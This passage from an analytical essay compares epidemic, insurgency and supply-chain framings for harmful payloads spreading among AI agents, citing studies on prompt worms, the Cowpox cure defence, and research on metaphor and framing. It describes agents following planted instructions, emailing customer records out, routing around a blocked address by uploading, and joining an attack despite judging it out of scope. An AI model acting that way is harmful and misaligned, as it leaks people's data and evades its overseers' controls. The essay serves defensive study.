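That calculation assumes even mixing. If the susceptible agents instead have 90% of their contacts with one another, an affected agent makes 3.6 contacts with susceptible agents, and R among them is 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.8. In a company of 1,000 agents, with no repeat infections, a payload that took hold could reach about 290 of the 400 susceptible agents. The company has as many immune agents as before, but they have too few contacts with the susceptible agents to protect them. Herd protection depends on the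 share of a susceptible agent's contacts that are with other susceptible agents, which has to be below 50% when R0 is 2.

Such clustering is quite likely. A company may buy one set of agents for customer service and another for programming, and the agents in each set will probably mostly message each other. If one set has a weakness, its agents will mostly interact with others that share it.

Protection is also rarely complete. If a defence prevents a fraction e of the adoptions that would otherwise occur, the threshold rises to

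v > (1 − 1/R0) / e

With R0 = 2 and a defence that prevents 80% of adoptions, the company has to protect 62.5% of its agents instead of 50%. With R0 = 6, the formula gives 104%, so protecting every agent would not be enough.

### Copies that are immune together

The herd immunity threshold is most useful when immunity varies between hosts. Copies of a model share their weights, so if one copy resists a payload, most of the others probably will too. An average level of protection can therefore be very misleading.

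Suppose a company finds that its agents resist 60% of test payloads, which is above the threshold of 50%. If the agents differ from one another in random ways, about 60% of them resist any given payload, so R is 0.8 and nothing spreads. But if all the agents run on one model, they may all resist the same 60% of payloads and all adopt the rest when they meet them. R is then zero for most payloads and 2 for the other 40%. The average is the same in both companies, but only one of them has herd immunity. (Real copies are less uniform than this, because their contexts differ and their choices are partly random.)

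The same uniformity makes a good patch very effective. A developer who fixes the weakness in the shared model can raise the immune share from nearly zero to nearly 100% in a single update, without working out a herd immunity threshold. Using several models makes it less likely that one payload will affect every agent, but then several developers have to fix their models, and different models often share weaknesses.

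A fixed threshold also depends on the payload staying the same. Measles vaccines have worked for decades because the parts of the virus they target have changed little, but an attacker can study a defence and rewrite the payload. If a new version raises the adoption probability in the example from 50% to 80%, R0 rises to 3.2 and the threshold to about 69%. The company with 60% immune was above the old threshold, but its R is now 1.28.

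Attackers can also make many attempts. If each new payload has a 1% chance of getting past a defence, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. None of the more than 150 further payloads tested in the *Mind Viruses* study got past its warning, but the success rate could still be as high as 2% per payload, and the next attacker may use a better search method than the study did.

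### A cure that spreads

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) proposed a defence that can also adapt. It used the system from *Agent Smith*, in which agents chat in pairs and a harmful image spreads between their albums. The defender controls only a few agents, which check conversations for signs of harm. When one of them finds the harmful image, it creates a harmless "cure" image that the agents' search tool ranks above the harmful one. Other agents then select the cure instead and pass it on in their chats.

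With 128 agents, four of them under the defender's control, the harmful image still affected about 74% of agents at the peak of one typical outbreak, compared with 99% without the defence. By round 50 the share had fallen to 3%, compared with 94% without the defence. But about 91% of agents had been affected at some point by round 32, because a defending agent could make the cure only after receiving the harmful image. The defence therefore worked more like a treatment than like herd immunity. Controlling 16 agents instead of four lowered the peak to about 40%.

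Edward Jenner's cowpox vaccine worked because an immune system that has dealt with cowpox also recognises smallpox. The agents in this simulation don't learn to recognise anything. The harmful image and the cure image compete for the same place in the search results, and an agent becomes susceptible again when newer images push the cure out of its album. The paper's mathematical analysis therefore compares conversion rates instead of using a herd immunity threshold. It shows that the harmful image will eventually disappear if the cure converts affected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones.

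The paper also tests what happens when the attacker responds. In round 65, the attacker released a new harmful image based on the cure, causing a second wave with a much lower peak than the first. The paper argues that defenders have a lasting advantage because a cure only has to rank highly, while a harmful image must also make the model misbehave. This may be true of the images, but each new attack still has time to spread before a defending agent encounters it.

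All the agents in these experiments ran on the same model, so a cure that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. Nobody knows how well a cure would spread among different models. The cure also made the agents' conversations monotonous, because they kept choosing the same one or two cure images. Both the cure and the harmful image spread through automatic copying between albums, so a company that turned off this copying would stop the harmful image from spreading without a cure.

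## How do disease words affect judgement and policy?

Critics of disease language worry that a word can steer people towards some remedies and away from others. For example, someone who thinks of a harmful image as an infection may look for a cure before considering whether to turn off the copying that spreads it. Psychologists have tested whether wording has this effect, mostly with reports about crime.

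### Crime as a virus or a beast

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or a literal wild animal. For the virus, they all wanted to find the source and prevent further spread, for example with a vaccine or better hygiene. For the animal, they all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "virus infecting" the city, and half that it was a "wild beast preying on" it. The crime figures were the same. When asked what Addison should do, some students favoured enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and others favoured reform, such as better education or less poverty. Four more experiments varied the wording and the task:

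| How the metaphor appeared | Task | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several words in the report | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word at the start | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Not in the report, but participants first gave a synonym for the word | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One word at the start | Choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
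| One word at the end | Choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read after it. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime figures instead.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They ran four experiments with 1,790 people and added a version of the report that called crime simply a "problem". Participants ranked five policies from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's follow-up study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, and scored one point for each enforcement policy among their first two choices. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". Two of the experiments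 also asked for people's preferences before they read the report. In one of these, reading the report in any version raised the average from 0.75 to 1.15, so reading about a crime wave had a much larger effect than the word used to describe it.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100), people rated it 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, "beast" readers chose enforcement about five percentage points more often than "virus" readers, both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one that Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran.

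The result therefore depends heavily on one ambiguous policy, neighbourhood watch. Among people in the combined data who did not choose it, about 43% of each group preferred enforcement. A further experiment avoided the problem by offering only police patrols or education reform, and 61.0% chose patrols after "beast" compared with 53.4% after "virus". But with 521 participants, a rough 95% range for that difference is −1 to 16 percentage points.

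Other studies also suggest that the effect is small and unreliable. Christmann and Göhring (2016) found the effect among 115 Germans in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, but it lost statistical significance when they counted mixed answers as the original study had. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* tested a subject closer to computer security and found that calling fraud an "enemy", a "virus" or an "issue" made no significant difference to support for policies against it. *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* found that comparing climate change to a medical problem had only small effects on people's beliefs.

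I don't think this evidence supports a single estimate, but a one-word metaphor probably shifts policy preferences by a few percentage points at most, and perhaps not at all. For comparison, Republicans in the 2015 study were 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement.

Metaphors may matter more when they shape a whole argument. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined experiments with 34,783 participants and found larger effects for metaphorical concepts than for metaphorical words. An engineer who plans defences around transmission rates and immunity is borrowing concepts from medicine as well as the word "virus". But none of these experiments asked people about AI. Researchers could give security managers the same incident report in the language of infection, software flaws or neither, and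 ask them to divide a budget between isolating agents, monitoring them and restricting their permissions.

### The "infodemic"

Disease language has already influenced debate about another kind of information. The political analyst David Rothkopf coined "infodemic" in 2003, during the SARS outbreak, for a mixture of facts, fear and rumour that modern technology spreads around the world. Few people used the word until February 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) applied it to an overabundance of information about COVID-19, both accurate and inaccurate. Simon and Camargo (2024), in *Infodemic*, found 54 Google Scholar entries containing the word up to the end of 2019, and over 23,000 between 2019 and 2023. Many writers came to use it loosely to mean misinformation.

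Simon and Camargo object that an epidemic has an identifiable cause, such as a virus, while false information comes from many people with different intentions. They also object to treating audiences as passive hosts, because people choose what to read, believe and share. Much information also reaches people by broadcast instead of passing gradually from person to person. Surveys during the pandemic suggested that many people knew fairly well where to find reliable information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a helplessly infected public.

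The Oxford Internet Institute's *Are we really living in an infodemic?* warns that the word "infodemic" could lead governments to ignore the structural causes of problems such as vaccine misinformation and, in the worst case, to violate human rights. *Autopsy of a metaphor* (2023), Simon and Camargo's longer article on the subject, also warns of state overreach. The survey evidence does not show that the word caused any particular policy.

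Even these critics concede that the word "infodemic" had some use. Simon and Camargo say it helped bring experts together early in the pandemic and got them thinking about solutions, and they accept that epidemiological models can help explain how information spreads. In *Going Viral*, Rubin and Holloway describe how the WHO quickly assembled a team of "mythbusters" after its director-general declared that the world was fighting an infodemic. The WHO could have set up the same team without using the word.

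The objection about passive hosts applies only partly to AI agents. People can usually decide whether to open an article, but an agent may have no choice about reading a memory file that its software loads automatically. It may still be able to choose whether to act on what it reads. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, while other agents refused. An adoption probability can summarise how often agents go along with such a plan, but changing that probability requires knowing their reasons.

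### What people may overlook

People who think of an AI failure as an infection naturally consider quarantine, surveillance and vaccination. All three appear in the AI literature. The Tencent researchers' 2026 epidemic model counts quarantined sessions as recovered, and the chemistry laboratory study called its false memories "vaccines". Surveillance lets a company find cases and trace contacts. These measures can be sensible, but they have drawbacks. For example, agents read private email and customer records, so a company that logs everything its agents read also collects a great deal of information about people.

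Disease language makes it easy to forget the attacker. Unlike a virus, a person who writes a prompt worm has a purpose. They may want money or secrets, study a company's defences, and be deterred or arrested. The headline of Cheek (2026), *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, mentions worms and attacks but not the people who make or release them. One person was probably behind the most prominent "mind virus" on Moltbook, so finding that person would have been more useful than tracing infections among the readers.

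Disease words can also make it easy to overlook what developers allow agents to do. The payload in *Share-Borne AI Virus* could spread only because assistants read files that other people's assistants had written. In the *Mind Viruses* study, payloads spread much better from SOUL.md, the agents' editable instruction file, than from other files. A developer could make SOUL.md read-only, which would help protect agents without teaching them to recognise any particular idea.

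Third, disease words leave out planning. One agent in the Hugging Face incident decided to build a way to delegate work instead of doing everything itself, and then organised hundreds of others. A virus can't plan a way around a quarantine, and a constant transmission rate wouldn't describe an agent that can.

But disease language can also draw attention to deeper causes. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's first experiments, people who read about crime as a virus were more interested in poverty and education than people who read about it as a beast. Public health also includes clean water and safe housing, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. A medical metaphor might therefore lead a company either to isolate agents or to repair the system they work in. The effect depends largely on which part of medicine people have in mind and what metaphor they would otherwise have used.

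### Bacteria and insurgents

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) seeks better comparisons for populations of AI agents. The paper begins with a simulation in which agents run 100 farms that grow hops or barley and must trade to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that invest more tend to acquire more of the new farms, which inherit their written principles. The agents also revise these principles after every round.

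Generous farms expand more slowly, so selfish principles can take over even if no farm persuades another. Chassang therefore tested whether farms could protect generosity by refusing to trade with selfish partners:

| Principles at the start | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer produced |
|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 14% | 17,016 |
| Also refuse partners who don't commit to sharing | 22% | 15,787 |
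| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 27% | 13,034 |
| Relax some of these rules when sharing becomes rare | 33% | 13,162 |

Refusing to trade looks like quarantine, but it works by denying selfish farms the means to expand. It also reduces production, because agents reject many useful trades. Sharing declined over time under all four sets of principles. In the simulation, competition can favour a bad trait without any transmission, a possibility that an infection model would miss. But the simulation assumes that successful agents can acquire resources and reproduce. Ideas and methods spread among the agents on Hugging Face, but Chassang notes that the official reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves there.

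Chassang suggests comparing that kind of spread to what happens in bacterial colonies. Bacteria inherit genes when they divide, but they can also pass small rings of DNA called plasmids to one another, sometimes across species. Plasmids help spread antibiotic resistance, much as files or messages can carry a useful method between unrelated agents.

Chassang draws three recommendations from this comparison. Low doses of antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria, so developers should avoid repeatedly exposing agents to weak safeguards that they can learn to defeat. Experiments that make agents better at evading safeguards should face oversight in proportion to the danger, as risky work with pathogens does. Developers could also keep some of their most capable models out of wide use, as doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve, so that other agents cannot adapt to those models before they are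 needed for monitoring.

The first recommendation depends on whether agents retain what they learn. Resistant bacteria pass their genes to their descendants, but an agent that gets past a safeguard and then loses its context passes nothing on to later agents unless its notes survive or a developer trains a model on the episode. A developer could therefore reduce the danger by controlling what persists between sessions, as well as by strengthening the safeguard. The third recommendation assumes that the reserve model is trustworthy, an assumption doctors don't need to make about a reserve drug.

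Chassang says the bacterial comparison is limited because agents can plan ahead, so the paper also compares them to insurgents, small groups of strategic actors who hide within a larger population. Governments fighting insurgents depend on information from civilians, who may provide more if the government offers them security and useful services. By analogy, the paper advises training ordinary agents to recognise misconduct, preserve the evidence and report it.

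This advice is useful if the surrounding agents are willing to act as informants. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined the attack instead. Copies of one model may also share the weakness they are supposed to report. "Insurgency" can mislead in the opposite direction from "infection", because it suggests lasting loyalties and grievances where an agent has only followed an instruction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that how people describe AI systems influences the roles they give those systems, and recommends concepts that match what the systems can demonstrably do.

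### Four descriptions of one incident

Suppose a company runs 400 agents. An attacker hides instructions in a document template that a supplier maintains. Forty agents open the template and begin emailing customer records to an outside address. Another 15 do the same after reading notes by the first 40, and five more after reading notes by those 15. All of them have permission to email anyone. When the company blocks the address, three agents find a way to upload the records to a website instead.

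| The company treats it as | First response | Longer-term remedy | What it may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Isolate the 60 agents and remove their notes | Warn the other agents and monitor what they read | The template and the email permission |
| Insurgency | Find the agents that are evading the block | Train agents to report suspicious instructions | Most of the 60 simply followed the text |
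| Supply-chain contamination | Withdraw the template and find every agent that opened it | Check suppliers' files before agents can open them | The 20 agents that read only notes |
| Software flaw | Remove the permission to email outsiders | Require approval before customer records leave the company | The attacker, who may try another route |

The company can use the counts to decide what is most urgent. The first 40 cases led to 15 more, and those led to five, so each generation was less than half the size of the one before. If the company withdrew the template but left the notes alone, it could expect only two or three more cases at that rate. If it isolated all 60 agents but left the template, any of the other 340 could still open it. Removing the email permission would immediately stop data from being sent by email, but not by upload.

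The company should probably do most of these things, and tell the supplier and the police. But to work out this order, it would have to ask which agents had read what and how many further cases each group had caused.

### Should researchers keep the vocabulary?

The strongest argument for epidemic language is that it encourages people to ask about populations and connections. Developers who think only of software flaws may test each model separately and miss an outbreak that depends on hand-offs between models. Thinking about contagion gives them a reason to test those hand-offs, look for agents with unusually many contacts, and check whether an agent's notes keep affecting readers after that agent has been reset.

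The argument against disease words is that people often use them without defining a case or a contact. Researchers have to define both when they write down an SIR model, but readers of a headline see only the conclusion. A manager who hears that 60 agents are "infected" may assume that somebody has already established that they affected one another. The manager may then pay for isolation and monitoring when the actual problem is that the agents share a bad template or have more permissions than they need.

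A different metaphor wouldn't solve this, since "insurgency" and "contamination" also leave things out. The Oxford Internet Institute asks journalists and academics for caution and rigour when describing misinformation, rather than simply a new metaphor. A careful report of the invented incident could say that 40 agents sent out customer records after opening a supplier's template, and that 20 more did so after reading other agents' notes. It could still call the second group a case of contagion, because readers would know what had passed between the agents and how far it had spread.
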